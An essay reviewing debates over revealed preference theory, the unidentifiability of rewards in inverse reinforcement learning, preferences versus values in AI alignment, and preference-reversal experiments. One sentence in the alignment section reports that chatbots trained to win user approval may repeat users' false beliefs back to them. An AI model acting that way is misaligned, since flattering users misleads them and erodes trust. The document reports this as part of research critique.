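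Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three meanings of "revealed preference theory". The first is a research programme that produced the tools for deriving utility functions from choices. The second is the claim that economists should use only data about choices as evidence. The third is the claim that preferences are only patterns in choice.

An economist can accept the tools and reject both claims, for example by fitting a function to people's purchases and then asking them why they bought what they did. She can also restrict the evidence to choices while believing that preferences are states of mind. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) points out that the word "revealed" suggests this combination, since choices can reveal only something other than themselves. Samuelson, who first used the term in 1948, may not have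 held the third claim. Guala notes that some scholars now doubt he was ever a committed behaviourist.

The rest of the dispute is about the third claim, which philosophers call behaviourism about preference. It is narrower than the old behaviourism in psychology because it covers only how economists use the word "preference". An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it more.

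### Sam's wasabi

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. If her preference is just what she chose, she prefers wasabi to whatever else was on the table, and we should expect her to take it again, but she almost certainly won't. According to the *argument from belief*, we can't tell what someone prefers from what they chose unless we also know what they thought they were choosing.

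The same choice can also come from opposite preferences. In one of Guala's examples, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony likes Vesuvio better but believes it is closed. Samuelson's theory avoided the problem by assuming that buyers know exactly what is on offer, as they more or less do with apples. Economists can't assume this when they study insurance or elections.

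An obvious repair is to count beliefs among the circumstances of a choice. Sam would then prefer avocado in the sense that she takes it when she believes it is avocado. Guala thinks this is sensible but that it defeats the purpose, because beliefs are just the kind of hidden mental state that behaviourists wanted to do without. They could try to define beliefs by behaviour too, but to infer what someone believes from what she does, we have to know what she wants. (Whether an observer could work out both at once is a separate question.)

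The *argument from causality* starts from the fact that economists often say someone chose an option because she preferred it. If Maya's preference for vegetarian food consists of her ordering falafel, this amounts to saying that she ordered it because she ordered it. A behaviourist can answer that the preference is a whole pattern of meals, so it is informative to say that tonight's falafel belongs to it. That is true, and such a pattern would easily pass the test of data compression, but it can't have caused tonight's order because the order is part of it.

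### Mindless economics and electrons

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical form of behaviourism in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). As Dietrich and List summarise their view, economists should test theories only against choices, and two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Gul and Pesendorfer also wanted economists, ideally, to represent choices as maximising something. They could accept that people have minds while denying that minds belong in economics.

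Dietrich and List find four mistakes in the case for treating preferences as only patterns of choice. The first is to treat the evidence available to a science as fixed. Better microscopes let biologists see what earlier biologists could only guess at, and economists may likewise find uses for interviews or brain scans. The second is to confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. The third is to infer that something doesn't exist because nobody can observe it. Physicists see only the trails electrons leave in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. The last is to decide in advance that a theory of choice must involve maximisation. Herbert Simon thought that people often settle for an option that is good enough, and only research can show whether he was right.

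Scientists normally accept that something, such as an electron, exists if their best theory can't be true without it, unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theory. The best theories of economic choice all include something that motivates people to act, as a preference does. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what it is made of. By this argument, economists should accept, at least for now, that preferences are real states of mind.

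Harman contrasts protons with moral facts, and Dietrich and List would put preferences with the protons. Their comparison of preferences to electrons is a good reply to anyone who rejects preferences just because they can't be observed directly. It is weaker as evidence that preferences exist, because the theory of electrons is far more accurate than the theory of consistent choice, which people often violate. Their argument allows for other reasons to doubt that preferences exist, and a sceptic could say that these violations are such reasons. Dietrich and List can reply that physicists also simplify when they describe a planet, but a sceptic will ask how much of the theory has to be true before we should believe in what it postulates.

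They also use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to argue that the disagreement matters in practice. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, she takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size produces both choices. She may be following a rule against taking the largest, she may hope that her host will think well of her, or she may not want to be the kind of person who takes the last big apple. These explanations can fit the same choices at the table, and Gul and Pesendorfer would have to treat them as one theory. But the explanations imply different answers if someone asks her why she chose as she did, and perhaps different choices when she is alone.

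The answer may also depend on what decision theory is used for. Dietrich and List report that Okasha, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), favours treating utilities as psychologically real when explaining choices, but as mere representations of preferences when advising people how to choose.

### Total evaluations and dispositions

If preferences are states of mind, economists should be able to say which ones. The philosopher Daniel Hausman infers the answer from what economists already assume. They assume that a person can rank any two options, that her ranking is consistent and fairly stable across time and contexts, and that she chooses the highest-ranked option she believes she can have. He argues that only a *total subjective comparative evaluation* could fit these assumptions. It is comparative, like any preference, and subjective because it ranks options as the person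 understands them, so Sam's ranking concerns avocado. It is total because it includes everything that affects her choice apart from her beliefs and what is possible for her.

The word "total" makes Hausman's sense of "preference" differ from the ordinary one. If Maya told the truth out of duty, she might say she would have preferred to keep quiet. On Hausman's account, she preferred telling the truth, because her sense of duty counted in the ranking. So nobody chooses against her preferences unless she is mistaken about the options. When Maya made the false expense claim, her total evaluation therefore put it first, even if her valuing honesty counted against it.

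Erik Angner objected in 2018 that people don't have such evaluations. Ranking every option by everything relevant would mean weighing an enormous number of considerations, and he thought cognitive science had more or less refuted the idea that people do this. He added that the economists who built the modern theory after the war took preferences as given and refused to say where they came from. Hausman conceded that some of his wording had invited Angner's reading, but said he had never claimed that people do all this weighing, since an evaluation can be total and still rest on a whim. He considered complete and consistent rankings an idealisation close enough to the truth for someone choosing from a short list of cars. He also thought the post-war economists had misdescribed their own practice.

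This answer makes Hausman's view more plausible but less informative. If an evaluation needn't involve any thought, "evaluation" means little more than a ranking that influences choice.

Guala accepts rankings of that kind but denies that they have to be mental. He thinks that preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt. We can know that salt dissolves in water, and use that fact, without knowing the chemistry. In Guala's example, saying that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza similarly means that he will refuse it in certain circumstances, given certain beliefs. The causal basis of the disposition is whatever makes him refuse, and it can vary. Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni. The next time someone offers it, he feels queasy and refuses. The time after that, he feels fine but remembers the illness and decides against it. Later he refuses out of habit, without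 thinking. He has had the same preference throughout, with three different causal bases.

Some causal bases aren't psychological. Guala compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. The buyer considers comfort, speed and price. To save effort, she compares two cars at a time and chooses the one that is better on two of the three. Car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so her preferences are circular. On the committee, one member ranks the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown, the second ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones, and the third ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith. If they vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are also circular, but because of the voting rule, since each member's own preferences are consistent.

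Economists also attribute preferences to households, and biologists attribute them to hermit crabs, which are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one when experimenters give them electric shocks. Guala concludes that preferences in general are neither behaviour nor states of mind. He thinks they are real causes, but that explaining them takes psychology in humans, sociology in committees and engineering in robots.

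A functionalist could reply that the committee has mental states too, since something in it plays the role of a preference. Guala thinks this wins the argument by redefining "mental", and leaves out the economists' dispute over whether to bring human psychology into their theories. Hausman has since accepted that his own account covers only human preferences. All of them think that something about an individual person, other than her choices, helps to produce those choices, so they have little left to disagree about in her case.

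### Coffee, tea and the black box

Johanna Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural view in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*. Her example is someone who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and thinks coffee would make her nervous. To give this person a single consistent preference, an economist has to describe the options in more detail, such as coffee on a relaxed day or tea before an important meeting. Everyday explanations instead mention a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. On the relaxed day she needn't have formed any attitude about what she would drink before a meeting, and Thoma thinks neither introspection nor psychology gives us much reason to suppose she did. The detailed preference therefore seems to describe what she would choose rather than a state of mind she consulted.

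*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) also answers the argument from belief. Thoma accepts beliefs only in the description of the options. An economist should describe the options consistently with what the person believes, and include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present or absent. On this account, Sam chose something she took to be avocado. The economist who says this mentions a belief without making any claim about what motivated her.

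Beck reports that Thoma sees three advantages in leaving motives in a black box. Economics keeps a clear boundary with psychology, doesn't depend on psychological theories that may turn out to be wrong, and applies to people who make decisions in quite different ways.

Hausman replies that the coffee case doesn't favour treating preferences as patterns of choice over treating them as states of mind, because nobody's actual choices are as detailed as the theory requires either. The woman drank coffee once and tea once, and an economist who has watched her for weeks may still be surprised when she drinks tea because of a sore throat. In practice the economist adds as much detail as he needs and treats the rest as an idealisation. Hausman also finds it awkward that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice on Thoma's account. One chose Bella Napoli when Vesuvio was available and the other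 chose it when Vesuvio was closed, but nobody could see that difference by watching them.

Hausman's other objection concerns choices that people never make. Thoma identifies preferences with what someone *does or would* choose. She has to include "would" because a person who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast can still prefer toast. But a choice that someone would make is only a prediction, and Hausman says that if it is true now, that is because she is now disposed to take the toast if she believes she can have either. He counts that disposition as a state of mind. Guala might not call it that, but the behavioural view does become harder to distinguish from its rivals once it includes hypothetical choices.

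Beck argues that functionalists get all the benefits of treating the mind as a black box. They define a preference by what it does, so they too can ignore how the brain does it. In Beck's view, economic theory can specify what a preference does, so functionalists don't have to rely on everyday talk of desires, as Thoma assumes they must. In the coffee case, the woman's preference would be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others, whether or not she is aware of it.

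Thoma anticipated this reply. She thinks that if a preference is simply whatever makes someone choose coffee, we learn nothing from hearing that they chose coffee because they preferred it. Beck grants that such explanations are shallow for a single cup. But he thinks that explanations of many choices together work like Jackson and Pettit's explanation that a container cracked because the water in it was boiling. A utility function that covers a large set of choices rules out every mechanism that couldn't produce all of them, so we learn something about the causes even if we never examine the mechanism itself.

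He also doubts that Thoma has kept motives out of her descriptions of options. A belief that the coffee is hot may affect the woman's choice while a belief about who washed the cup does not, and the natural explanation is that she cares about the heat but not about who did the washing. Economists who include only the features that affect her choice are then using information about her motives without calling it that, so the two approaches would gather the same facts. This is a good objection to the claim that the behavioural view needs less information, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

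Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends the behavioural view by arguing that the complaints about circularity and missing causes rely on a theory of explanation that behaviourists should reject. She recommends a unificationist theory, on which explaining something means, roughly, showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other things as well. A preference can then explain a choice without causing it. But such an explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if a preference changed, as economists often do.

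Beck considers whether behaviourists could also explain choices causally, on the theory that one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. According to utility theory, someone who prefers coffee to tea will also prefer a coin toss for coffee or nothing to one for tea or nothing. To test whether the first choice causes the second, we would have to change the first choice and nothing else, for instance by making her hand land on the wrong cup. She would presumably still bet on coffee, since whatever made her want it is unchanged. The two choices go together because they have a common cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do.

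Christopher Clarke offers a more modest defence of the behavioural view. As Beck presents it, Clarke treats "preference" as a technical term that needn't be related to belief as the everyday word is. On this view, ascribing a preference means saying what someone would choose in certain circumstances, and an economist can explain a choice by a change in those circumstances. If that works, accepting or rejecting the behavioural view may be a matter of philosophical taste. Beck agrees that economists can often rephrase their claims this way, but objects that the circumstances will have to include people's expectations, which brings back the psychology that behaviourists set out to avoid.

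### What a modeller can use and predict

Suppose an economist has watched the woman in the coffee case on thirty mornings, none of them before an important meeting. She drank coffee every time. She has an important meeting tomorrow.

If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, the economist may use the thirty choices and no other kind of evidence. A function that always ranks coffee above tea fits those choices perfectly, and he can use it to predict what she will do if the price of tea falls. But he has no grounds for expecting the meeting to matter until he has seen her or other people choose before a meeting.

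Thoma would let him find out what she believes about the meeting and the coffee. He could then describe tomorrow's options differently from the earlier ones, and he would know that his thirty observations may not apply. He still couldn't tell from them which drink she will choose. Beck says that a function ranking coffee first every day would misdescribe her decision mechanism, even though it fits all thirty mornings. Thoma can also say that the function is wrong, because it misdescribes what she *would* choose.

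On Hausman's view, the economist can also ask her what she wants from a drink. If she says that she likes coffee but wants to be calm in meetings, and that coffee makes her nervous, he can predict that she will choose tea before he has ever seen her drink it. He can predict that she will go back to coffee if someone tells her that it is decaffeinated. These predictions could fail, because she may be wrong about herself or change her mind on the day, but he can check them.

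Feelings can be evidence in the same way. Guala imagines that neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there won't be a fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Beck points out that Tony's regret is a reason to think he would contribute if others did, and that a behaviourist has no simple way to explain why. An organiser who knew about Tony's regret would try to persuade him, but not Vince, that the neighbours will give.

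According to Guala, what other evidence is useful depends on who or what is making the decision. An economist who interviewed the hiring committee would find three people with sensible, consistent rankings, but would also have to read the voting rules to predict the committee's choices. If the university told members to give two points to their first choice and one to their second, Smith, Jones and Brown would tie on three points each, even though no member had changed her mind about the candidates.

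## Whether behaviour is enough to determine what a person values

A single person has no voting rules for an economist to read. Her actions depend on both what she wants and how she gets from wanting to acting, but the economist sees only her actions.

Suppose Maya tells her colleagues that she is dieting, and then takes cake instead of salad in the canteen. She may want the cake more than she wants to lose weight, in which case she has chosen well. Or she may want to keep to her diet and have given in to temptation.

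### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this problem is. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from her behaviour. Such programs usually assume that people choose the best option, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a program could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational people are.

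In their set-up, a person's *policy*, π, lists what she would do in every situation. Her *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much she wants it. Her *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her good sense, biases and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer who knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, can predict all her actions. He still can't work out her planner *p* and reward function *R*, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

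Many pairs therefore fit Maya's choice, including these:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Grabs any cake in sight, otherwise takes the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Salad |
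| Grabs any cake in sight, otherwise takes the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the fully rational, fully anti-rational and indifferent explanations degenerate. Anyone could write them down for any behaviour just by copying the policy into the planner or the rewards.

More observations don't settle which explanation is right. Suppose Maya picks salad whenever she orders lunch the evening before. This fits the temptation explanation, since she can't see any cake when she orders. It also fits the fully rational explanation, if she wants cake at the counter and salad when she orders ahead. The anti-rational explanation fits too, if she wants salad at the counter and cake when she orders ahead, and picks the opposite each time.

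Someone who only wants to predict Maya's lunches can ignore the differences between the pairs that fit her policy, because they all predict the same lunches. But the differences matter to someone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to point out that a helper who knows nothing about her rewards has no safe course. Whatever he does, there is some reward function under which his shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any helper could have.

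### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, looks as if it should exclude a contrived explanation like anti-rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

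If a program outputs a planner and reward function that match Maya's behaviour, it needs only one more instruction to output her policy: run the planner on the rewards. So no explanation of her behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer who already has the policy needs only a line or two to write a degenerate explanation, such as "follow the policy, and set all rewards to 0". Degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

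Maya would also behave exactly the same if we reversed the sign of every reward in the temptation story and had the planner reverse it back before using it. The two reversals hardly lengthen a program, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to keep to her diet or to break it.

These results hold for programming languages in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of Maya is the single character 0, but they would need to know that explanation already.

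Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how biased a person is, and when. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone would include the sizes of many such effects. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

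If the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation may be as simple as the degenerate ones, but we still couldn't use Occam's razor to choose between it and its twin.

### What a rational person's choices leave open

Even if an observer assumes that Maya is perfectly rational, which rules out temptation and anti-rationality as explanations, her choices still fit many reward functions. For example, if every option has a reward of 0, every choice is a best choice, including cake.

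Adding the same amount to every reward, or doubling them all, also leaves her behaviour unchanged. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) compare the added amount to something she gets for free, and doubling to a change of units. Neither change is a problem, because her options stay in the same order.

*Potential shaping*, which is less obvious, moves reward from one moment to another. Suppose Maya has a salad on her desk, worth 1, and the cake counter is across a courtyard. On one theory, setting off for the counter is worth 0, eating the cake is worth 2, and coming back without it is worth 0. On another, setting off is worth 3, eating the cake −1, and coming back without it −3. Both theories give a total of 2 for getting the cake and 0 for turning back, so both predict that she will go and eat it, even though on the second she likes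 setting off and dislikes cake.

In general, one can pick any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s* and add

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the fraction of its worth that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is 3 at the counter and 0 elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping and rescaling together amount to choosing a new zero and unit for the total reward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities leave the same choice open.

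Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much a person's choices leave undetermined about her rewards when she usually, but not always, takes the better option. In 10 situations with 3 options each, there are 30 rewards to find. The frequencies of her choices give only 20 independent numbers, because the frequencies in each situation must add up to 1. This leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

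Observing Maya in a second, sufficiently different environment usually removes this freedom, although one can still add the same constant to every reward. For example, someone could lock the courtyard door, so that she can set off but can't get through. She will now eat the salad if she wants the cake, but keep trying the door if she likes setting off. Cao and colleagues show that comparing two people with the same rewards but different degrees of patience can also work, though it is hard to see how an observer would know that their rewards are the same.

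All these results assume that the observer knows how Maya gets from rewards to choices, but he doesn't have to assume that she is perfectly rational. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer, as Maya's may when she sees the cake. If she foresees this and plans around it, and the observer knows that she does, her choices determine her rewards up to a form of potential shaping. So a bias does little harm if the observer knows about it, but an unknown bias is a much bigger problem. Observing Maya in new environments can't solve it, because her policy already covers what she would do in all of them.

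Assuming that people are nearly rational can still work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers rarely want to arrive late, so a model that treats their routes as roughly what they want is unlikely to be badly wrong. The assumption is much riskier for dieters, who may eat things they would prefer to avoid.

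### The principle of charity

Philosophers found a similar problem in language. In an example from Donald Davidson, someone sees a ketch sail past and hears his companion admire the handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The companion may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. His remark depends on both what he believes and what he means, so a listener can't tell from the remark alone which explanation is right.

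In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin to understand people without knowing their language or their beliefs. He answered that the interpreter has to assume that they are mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right. This is the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought the assumption was necessary because, if we couldn't find someone mostly reasonable, we would have no grounds for saying that they had beliefs at all. He accepted that more than one interpretation might remain, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

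David Lewis generalised the problem in a 1974 paper, also called "Radical Interpretation". He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked what else we would need to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Under Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter should attribute to Karl, as far as possible, the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. An interpreter who follows this principle can say that Maya gave in to temptation at lunch, but not that she has spent her life pursuing whatever she least wants.

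Armstrong and Mindermann reach much the same position. People often agree about who is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to human observers as well as to computers. So people must share assumptions about one another that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. But charitable interpreters can still disagree. If a woman breaks her diet at lunch, an interpreter who thinks everyone should watch their weight will think she gave in to temptation, while one who thinks diets are silly will think she sensibly chose a meal she enjoys.

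Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared assumptions *normative*, and present their result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is only partly right. What Maya wants is a descriptive fact about her, and it may also be a fact about human brains that people rarely aim at the opposite of what they want. But calling her choice a *mistake* requires a standard of good reasoning, as correcting Lonnie's craving for milk did.

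### A hidden fact or no fact

The theorem doesn't show whether Maya's mind has wants and planning as separate parts. If it does, they are like the sides of a rectangular field of 1,200 square metres. The field has definite sides, but we can't work them out from its area, because it could measure 30 metres by 40 or 20 by 60. If it doesn't, her mind is like an irregular pond of the same area, which has no length and width to discover.

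Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only with four tens. The odds are against his having them, but his confident manner suggests that he does. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be trusting the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and be trusting his manner. Her call fits both explanations, although her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to find out whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low. That works only if we can tell what the parts of the program stand for, which is much harder with a brain.

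Someone who thinks preferences are states of mind can therefore accept the theorem and look for evidence inside the person. That option isn't available to someone who thinks a preference is just a pattern in choices, because the rival explanations all describe the same pattern. Such a person has to say that Maya prefers cake at the counter, and that "she gave in" is not a different hypothesis about what she prefers.

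The most obvious further evidence is what Maya says. But speech is also behaviour, so the theory that she always pursues the opposite of what she wants can explain her words too. Her statement that she is dieting helps only if we assume that people usually know what they want and try to tell the truth about it.

A racing heart isn't a choice, so physiological evidence could in principle distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions about everything Maya does. But researchers would first have to establish that a racing heart goes with temptation rather than, say, delight, and the natural way to do that is to study people whose wants we think we already know.

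It is therefore hard to avoid making assumptions about human beings in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make rational use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. Always taking the worst option saves no effort, so this assumption counts heavily against anti-rationality. It also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought, such as Maya's order the evening before.

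Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that this "may avoid" the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and were more doubtful, because applying them seemed extremely difficult and required assuming that human goals are roughly those of evolution. Giving more weight to longer thought also needs defending, because it suits a dieter but perhaps not someone who overthinks everything and enjoys herself only when she acts on impulse.

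### Preferences in place of values

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Those who learn this from people's choices have to assume some kind of planner. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × *U*(*c*)),

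where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility and β is how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

Suppose Maya chooses cake over salad three times out of four. Then β multiplied by the difference in utility between cake and salad must be about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). β could be 1 and the difference 1.1, or β could be 2 and the difference 0.55. β could also be −1 and the difference −1.1, which would mean that she prefers salad and tends to choose what she likes less. Her choices determine only the product, and researchers rule out the last possibility by assuming that β is positive.

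Developers often train chatbots in a similar way, by having people choose between two responses and fitting a reward function to their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises this practice for treating users as though they knew everything, when they may hold false beliefs. A chatbot that learns to win their approval may repeat those beliefs to them.

Researchers have known for some time that their models of human choice are usually wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving them by adding known biases by hand or by learning from data how people choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for adjusting β for a whole type of question. If a question tends to bias people, these methods also discount the answers of those who avoided the bias. Such adjustments can improve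 estimates of people's preferences, but they still assume that preferences are what researchers should look for.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works on alignment, and annotated 94 that dealt centrally with aligning AI to values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent didn't say which group's values they meant.

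These figures probably exaggerate the pattern in the field. The four starting papers include *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and two of the others are about training language models with human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to be about preferences. The annotators also disagreed fairly often. They agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, 75 per cent on whether it defined values, and just 51 per cent on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The finding that 53 per cent of papers treat values as fixed therefore means little.

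Some researchers distinguish stated preferences from human values. Smart and colleagues quote the 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and others on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang's team wrote that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values more broadly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be a poor substitute for values even if researchers could infer them perfectly. A preference leaves out the reason for the ranking. If Maya chose the cake for its taste, she will probably choose it again tomorrow. If she chose it because a colleague had baked it and she values kindness, she may refuse a better cake from a shop. A list of her preferences won't show how she would judge an option that isn't on it, but knowing what she counts as kind might.

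Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people's values don't always produce a complete ranking of their options. Someone who has to choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and either one number is higher or the two are equal. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides.

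This picture of Maya at the counter is more believable, but it makes the inference harder. An observer now has to work out several values, a way of weighing them and a way of deciding, all from the same choice of cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not be enough. They suggest also using language models, which learn from human writing how people use words such as "kind" and "helpful". An observer could then learn what Maya probably means by "kind", but not how much kindness matters to her.

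## Whether preferences exist before people are asked

If an observer can't tell from Maya's lunches how much kindness matters to her, they could ask how much extra she would pay for a cake because a colleague had baked it. She would probably name a figure, perhaps £2. But she may never have thought about it before, and the figure may not have existed until she named it.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic came to think that people often form preferences only when someone asks about them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic explains three views of preferences using a joke about baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. On the first view, a preference is like a body temperature, and people report it as well as they can, like an umpire who calls pitches as he sees them. On the second, people know their preferences as directly as they know the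 multiplication table, like an umpire who calls pitches as they are. On the third, people form preferences when asked, like an umpire who says pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third view fits the evidence best, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

### A safe bet and a long shot

The main evidence comes from bets like these two, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered to students:

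- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average they pay almost the same:

0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers depend only on how much a student wants to play each bet, he should ask more for the one he chose. But in about 42 per cent of all cases across six pairs, students chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. They made the opposite switch in only 3 per cent. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

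Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this. They thought someone who has to name a price starts from the amount he could win, here $16, and doesn't reduce it enough to allow for the poor odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The students' selling prices for the long shots were $3.56 above the average payout. When a second group named the most they would pay to *buy* each bet, their prices for the long shots were close to the average payout, and reversals were less common.

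The two psychologists later repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Slovic reports that, for one pair of bets, about 88 per cent of the gamblers put a higher price on the long shot, and so did 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safe bet. Knowing which bet someone had chosen was therefore almost no help in predicting which one he would price higher, which is hard to explain if he was reporting the same preference both times.

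### Attempts to remove the effect

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections and designed their experiments to deal with them. They gave people stronger incentives, let them say they were indifferent, and checked whether the order of the tasks mattered. They also had economists run the sessions, in case people behaved oddly around psychologists. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes. Robert Reilly, for example, put the money on a desk in front of each participant, and found somewhat fewer reversals but still a substantial number.

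Random error may well be part of the explanation for preference reversals without being all of it. People could have stable preferences but make random errors in reporting them, and this could produce reversals that mostly go in one direction. If everyone preferred the long shot but chose carelessly, their choices would split about evenly while their prices favoured the long shot, much as in the first experiment. But those students didn't describe their choices as careless. Most of them never rated a preference as "slight", and they rated the preferences they later reversed just as strongly as the others. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safe bet three times out of three, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with all his answers. Collins and James (2015) argue that random variation and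 the way of asking together explain the reversals.

Another possibility is that choices reveal what people want and only the prices are distorted. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding a cash option. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then asks her to choose between $5 and each bet. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot. If she takes the safe bet over the $5, she has underpriced the safe bet. If she prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, her choices are circular, because she first chose the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular, and overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two thirds.

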